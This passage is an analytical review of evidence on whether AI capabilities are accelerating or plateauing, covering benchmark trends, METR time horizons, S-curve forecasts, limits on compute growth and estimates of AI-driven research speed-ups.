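Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the trend more formally in April. It used four measures of progress, which were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

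None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test could not have directly detected an approaching limit. Two allowed progress to slow partway through, but the data favoured a speed-up.

The exception, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and progress on it followed one straight line throughout. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, though Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use RL.

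METR examined internal Anthropic data from August to October 2026 and found a further acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that number very uncertain.

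If this is right, the returns to compute have recently improved. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also noted that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that its index might exaggerate real improvement. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone support a different reading, that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

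### Repeated tests on the same tasks

ARC-AGI-3 shows why a record must use the same test conditions throughout. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the model has to work out. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, no frontier model scored above about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

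OpenAI advertised 99.9% for the same model, using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's neutral Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which rival developers cannot use. The change of harness alone added 37 points. Comparing July's 30% with 99.9% would therefore exaggerate the progress between the two models, but the best Standard score still doubled in six weeks.

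Even after a model completes a benchmark, some measure of its performance may still have room to improve. With the second harness, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers did on average, and later models could use even fewer actions.

Other repeated tests show large gains too. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, collected several of them:

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
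|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks (reproducing published research) | 21% in 2024 | 78% with a model from late 2025 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 17% in October 2024 | 64% in February 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing tasks) | 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% for GPT-6 Astra |

The Terminal-Bench comparison is the least reliable, because the benchmark's team measured the older model while OpenAI reported the score for Astra. People are also more likely to repeat a test when they expect a better result, so a collection like this may leave out benchmarks on which models made little progress.

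### Why time horizons became hard to measure

METR's time horizon has no maximum in theory, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. METR (2026) models the chance that an agent with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The slope β describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR can see in the data where a model's success rate crosses 50% if the model often fails on long tasks, but has to extrapolate beyond the data if it succeeds on most of the longest ones.

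Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than that. The model's horizon is about 43 hours if each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, and about 69 hours if each doubling lowers them by 0.4. A few unexpected successes or failures could produce a difference of that size.

METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, according to a statistical study by Nguyen and Fithian. METR put that model's horizon at at least 16 hours and said that its tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. METR stopped the series because its test was too easy, but a reader could have thought the trend itself had ended.

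METR published a replacement in November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on some of the new tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

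Such time horizons are less exact than they look. METR (2026) has warned that readers overstate the precision of its measurements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of how long people took and used an expert's estimate instead.

Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so early progress looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was. The result gives no sign of a later slowdown, because the models of 2025 and 2026 made their gains in the range where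 each doubling is harder.

### The S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

The most detailed statistical argument for a plateau appeared in February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ1 d + δ2)))

Here d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth accelerates up to the curve's inflection point and slows after it. METR had tried such a curve earlier and found an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

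This kind of curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling. METR had put o3, released in April 2025, at about 1.5 hours, and GPT-5, released in August, at a little over two, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and about four and a half hours. METR's figure for Claude Mythos, a few months later, was at least 16 hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about 3.6 hours, but this explains only a small part of the gap. In a chart in Alexander's post, the next model released after the analysis already departs from the fitted curve.

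The way Ge and colleagues measured errors helps explain the result. They minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits a line to the horizon's logarithm. An error of 20% is less than a second for GPT-2 and about half an hour for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, so the last few models almost entirely determine the S-curve. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 compared with 340), but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR didn't try to minimize that error. They also tested each curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

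Their second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. When one technology levels off, rapid growth in the other can keep the product rising. They prove that a series of such curves can look exponential for a long time and then flatten after the last one. They estimate the inflection point as 21 November 2024 for base models, close to the time of the wall reports, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

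This version matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then fell below it. METR's trend at the time was a doubling every seven months, which would raise GPT-5's original two-hour horizon to only six or seven hours by July 2026. Claude Mythos had passed that level by May, so both forecasts were too low. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week makes the predicted flattening still less likely, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

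Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They did not claim that their own forecast was reliable, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, still claims that the inflection has already passed. Their projection failed, but they are right that nobody can tell from a past trend whether researchers will find another technology when the current one levels off.

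Alexander replies that every exponential must end, but that people regularly announce the end too early. For example, forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar power growth would level off, and it did not. If nothing is known about what drives a trend, he would expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the scaling era from 2019, which gives seven more years on average and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The 22% is 2/9, from the rule that a trend of age T has an x / (T + x) chance of ending within the next x years.

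The answer depends on the starting date. If the trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the same rule gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. The rule is also meant for cases where nothing is known about the underlying process, and Alexander agrees that such knowledge is a better guide. Here, much is known about how quickly the inputs are growing.

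### The case for doubting the record

The AI100 report, written by a panel of 12 experts under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, is the most authoritative recent statement of doubt. According to Constantin's summary, scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but new, high-quality data and affordable compute are running short. The panel also sees no clear effect of AI in macroeconomic data or company returns.

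These claims are about inputs and economic benefits. The panel does not predict that progress will stop, because it expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. If anything, it describes what developers have been doing since the 2024 reports that AI had hit a wall.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a deeper objection in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that better prediction of words is not the same as understanding. The first point is correct, and no run of good results can refute it. His forecast of a wall, however, came a year before GPT-4. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that models have so far passed every predicted plateau, but accept that one could still come.

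Ord's objection is harder to answer with benchmark scores. RL works best where a computer can check the answer and developers care enough to train heavily, so he thinks benchmarks represent other abilities less well than they did before reasoning models. He also expected METR's horizons to keep rising partly because developers spend more on inference, and a test that doesn't measure cost would not show that. He forecast only a little slowing in 2026, so continued growth on such tests that year is consistent with his view.

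Several findings support him. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two had the highest ECI scores. Gains also differ between fields where computers can check the answers. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a record 170 on a mathematics version of the index but 164 on a software version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

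Most of these results show how capable models were on one date. A model can be far below the human standard and improving quickly, or just above it and no longer improving. To show a plateau outside the trained domains, researchers would have to give the same tasks to models from different dates and find no improvement.

Naam comes closer to doing this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Models there complete much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predicted.

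This is evidence that benchmarks overstate both the level and the growth of useful ability. But it covers only four months at one company, and it still shows growth, though slower than forecast. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which also shows continued improvement on real work.

### What data would show a flatline

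A flatline would be easy to see on the ECI if it lasted long enough. At 14 points a year, the best score should rise from 174 to about 188 by November 2027. The 90% interval for a leading model usually extends about three points either way, so a best score still near 174 would be clearly off the trend. GPT-4's 50 weeks at the top show that this alone would be insufficient. The evidence would have to meet further conditions:

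1. Compute and research effort kept growing. Developers would need to disclose their training compute, which most no longer do, or give it to an independent auditor.
2. Several leading developers stalled together. If the leader stood still while others caught up, the cause could be a single company's lead, as in 2023.
3. The tests had room for improvement, and their harness, scoring and token budgets stayed the same.
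4. The stall appeared on open-ended work as well as on mathematics and programming.
5. Unreleased models had stalled too.

The last condition has become more important in 2026. According to Live Science, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. If developers withheld their best models for a year, the public record would be flat while capability inside the companies kept rising. If they stopped training instead, capability would stop rising because the inputs had stopped.

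OpenAI has asked other developers to publish comparable perplexity figures, which could show whether pre-training in particular has stalled. But a company whose base models were already close to the lowest achievable loss would report tiny improvements even if its methods worked well, and its RL training could still be producing better models.

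## How long compute can keep growing

Progress can slow even if the returns to compute stay the same, because developers may add compute more slowly. The argument's fourth premise is that they will have to. Few people doubt this in the long run, since spending that triples every year would soon exceed the world economy's output. People disagree about when compute growth will slow, by how much, and whether better methods can make up for it.

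### What is growing, and how fast

"Compute growth" can refer to several quantities. The rates below come from Epoch AI's trends page and its report *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5 times |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 times |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 times |
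| World stock of AI compute, in 2025 | about 3 times |
| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Capital spending by the large cloud companies | 1.7 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times |

The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips. Developers managed this partly by taking a larger share of the chips and partly by training for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

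Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A developer in that position could also make its biggest run several times larger without buying more chips, but it would have to give up experiments it uses to find better algorithms.

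The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Training on the whole site for nine months would use 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP if each H100 sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak. That is 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so much larger runs are still possible.

There is less room for fivefold yearly growth. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. On the same assumptions, a nine-month training run there would use 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP and finish in October 2028. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would require about 9 × 10^28 FLOP by then. To reach that, a developer would need two or three sites of that size, or less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster.

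### When each limit is likely to bind

| Limit | Expected date | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of text | After 2026 | Nesov |
| Length of a training run | May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029) | Epoch AI |
| Developers' share of the world's chips | Within a few years of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Money | After 2028 or 2029, unless revenue reaches $1 trillion a year | Nesov |
| Electricity | Not before 2030 | Epoch AI |

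**Length of a run.** Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Beyond a certain length, a developer does better to wait, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. For a run that must end on a given date, the result of T years of training is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

where r is the rate at which chips and algorithms improve. The result is greatest when T = 1/r. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, r is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Once runs reach that length, fivefold growth in their compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Better algorithms would bring this limit forward: if they improved tenfold a year, the best length would be less than five months.

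**Chips.** OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. If the stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate for new chips, their share would reach 80% in three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. The market was already tight in May 2026, when Epoch reported that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year.

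Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Once the leading developers can no longer take over other companies' chips, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if total AI compute does too. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of today's world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

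Revenue is rising quickly, but from a much lower level. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached about $45 billion by May. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that developers' revenue typically grows about threefold a year, and note that investors still fund most of their spending. Investors could therefore stop funding compute growth well before it reaches any physical limit.

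A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have probably already started work on most of the largest sites that will open by the end of 2028. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company expects a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would slow from threefold a year to about 2.5-fold. Local opposition may limit construction before the physical supply of power does. Companies cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

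Nesov expects developers to cope with a shortage of new text by training on the same text several times. They can also train on data that models generate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works best in mathematics and programming, where a developer can have a model write many problems and keep only the answers that pass a check.

None of these limits implies that compute growth will stop suddenly. Even if capital spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding to their stock of chips, and each year's chips would be better than the last. Epoch AI rejects the idea of a "wall" in 2029.

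### What slower compute growth would do to progress

By Ord's figures, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, because physical compute grows fourfold and better algorithms multiply that by three. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the yearly gain in capability is proportional to log 12.

If growth in physical compute falls to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold instead of twelvefold, and progress slows by about 28% (log 6 / log 12 ≈ 0.72). If physical compute stops growing, progress continues at 44% of its earlier pace, through better algorithms alone.

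Both results assume that algorithms keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. In the long run, the exponential growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E, so halving the growth rate of experimental compute also halves the growth rate of algorithmic quality.

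They also tried a version in which the number of researchers matters too. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would slow progress by about 90%.

The next table applies these assumptions to the ECI, starting from its current pace of 14 points a year. The third row shows roughly what would happen in the long run if spending on chips stayed flat but chips kept improving.

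| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms depend on compute and staff | Algorithms depend on compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| 2 times | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 1.5 times | 8.5 | 5 | 4 |
| None | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |

With a fixed number of chips, researchers would keep running experiments and finding improvements, but each doubling in algorithm quality would take longer than the one before. The pace of progress would therefore approach the zero in the last column gradually, rather than drop to it suddenly.

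Algorithms may depend on compute in another way, because some methods only help in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

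But developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were growing. If compute stood still, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed budget. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, where compute has kept growing. The truth probably lies between the outer columns of the table, since experiments need compute but some improvements, such as cleaner data, need less than others.

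Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. With this slowdown, AI agents would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer for harder milestones, because more of the time needed to reach them comes after growth slows. It is also longer if returns to compute diminish faster than in their main model. In that version, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

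The forecast's dates already look too late. It started from a trend of horizons doubling every seven months, which would put a one-week horizon in late 2027 at the earliest. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached about a working week in 2026, though on a different set of tasks. This doesn't test the main claim, that progress slows in proportion to compute growth, because compute growth has not yet slowed.

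### Ord's forecast and Nesov's

Ord expects compute scaling to contribute perhaps half as much to future progress as people had come to expect, but he does not forecast a plateau. He does not mean that progress at any given moment will be half as fast, because pre-training, RL and inference each have their own dynamics and new ideas could revive any of them. If "half" means half the logarithmic growth in compute, his view matches the second row of the table, where the ECI gains 7 to 10 points a year.

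He expects appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He saw further gains to come in 2026 because developers could increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that, and because a large amount of new compute was about to arrive.

He also allows that a new form of scaling may start another S-curve as the current one levels off, as reasoning models did in late 2024. With only one example, it is unclear whether developers were lucky that the new method arrived when it did, or whether they usually have several promising ideas and pursue the next one only when the current one becomes expensive. If they usually have several, another new method would probably follow.

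Ord's forecast is harder to refute because another S-curve could begin. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year through 2028, he could be wrong about compute, or developers could have found something new. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew what the developers had changed.

Nesov thinks the slowdown will come later. He attributes the impression that pre-training stalled in 2024 to a lack of larger models on the market. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were the first models to gain capability from substantially more pre-training than GPT-4 had. He estimates that they used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and that models of 2028 to 2030 might use 900 times GPT-4's. Based on Ord's figure for GPT-4, that would be about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, close to what Colossus 2 could deliver in nine months.

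Nesov expects pre-training growth to slow after that unless an AI company takes in about $1 trillion a year. Even with that revenue, the next large step might have to wait until the mid-2030s while chipmakers expand production. He and Ord agree that compute growth must slow, but differ by a year or more on when. They may also differ on how much the remaining growth is worth, since Ord's case rests largely on the poor returns to RL and inference, while Nesov's figures are about the supply of compute for pre-training.

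### Whether AI research can make up the difference

If AI systems did much of the research themselves, algorithms might improve fast enough to offset slower growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues examine a stronger possibility, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Their calculation has three steps:

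1. Research effort and the quality of algorithms have both grown about threefold a year, so a 15% rise in effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% better.
2. A 15% gain in effective compute adds about one ECI point.
3. To keep the cycle going, that extra point must raise research effort by another 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is no more than 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

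The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Epoch's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If so, the return to research is about twice as high and the threshold falls to 7%, which AI would already exceed by the engineers' figure. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

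AI would have to speed up research less to offset a slowdown in compute growth than to start a self-sustaining acceleration. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute growing 12-fold. If staff and experimental compute kept growing as before, AI would have to double research effort every year on top of that growth. Capability rises by about 16 ECI points a year in this model, so each point would have to increase research effort by a little over 4%. If experiments made up half of research effort and their compute growth halved as well, each point would have to add about 6%.

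The requirement is therefore within the range of current estimates. The engineers' fourfold gain would meet it. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would be just enough to reach 4% but not 6%. Both figures are for individual productivity, which overstates the gain in research as a whole because experiments also need compute.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With a threshold of 15%, the current gain would be 1.5% to 3% per ECI point, too little to offset a halving of compute growth.

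His best evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Without human help, its models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, while the ECI implied a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence that AI could not yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up researchers, because a model that needs occasional correction can still save them a lot of time.

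The Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives further arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved suddenly because computers could check their answers. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. But with the same number of chips, researchers working that fast would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, so the extra work would help least when compute is short.

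The strongest evidence that such an offset has begun is METR's study of Anthropic, which attributed most of a recent doubling in the pace to AI. Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos might instead reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR ruled this out, though outsiders cannot check its data. If METR is right, the gain would more than offset the 28% slowdown in the worked example.

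### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

| View | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Appreciable slowing could begin | Slower progress, unless a new form of scaling appears |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons grow at their past rate | Growth begins to slow along with OpenAI's compute |
| Nesov | Pre-training keeps growing | Pre-training keeps growing, and slows only later |
| Naam | Rapid progress without a runaway acceleration | The same, unless there is a conceptual breakthrough |
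| Patel | No date, but faster progress once AI matches the best researchers | The same |

Forecasters have estimated how likely the last possibility is. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

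The ECI may not settle the disagreement quickly. If the present trend continues, the score would be 188 in November 2027 and 202 a year later. If compute growth halved immediately and algorithms were unaffected, the scores would be about 184 and 194. The four-point gap in 2027 would be hard to distinguish from measurement error, but the eight-point gap in 2028 would be much clearer.
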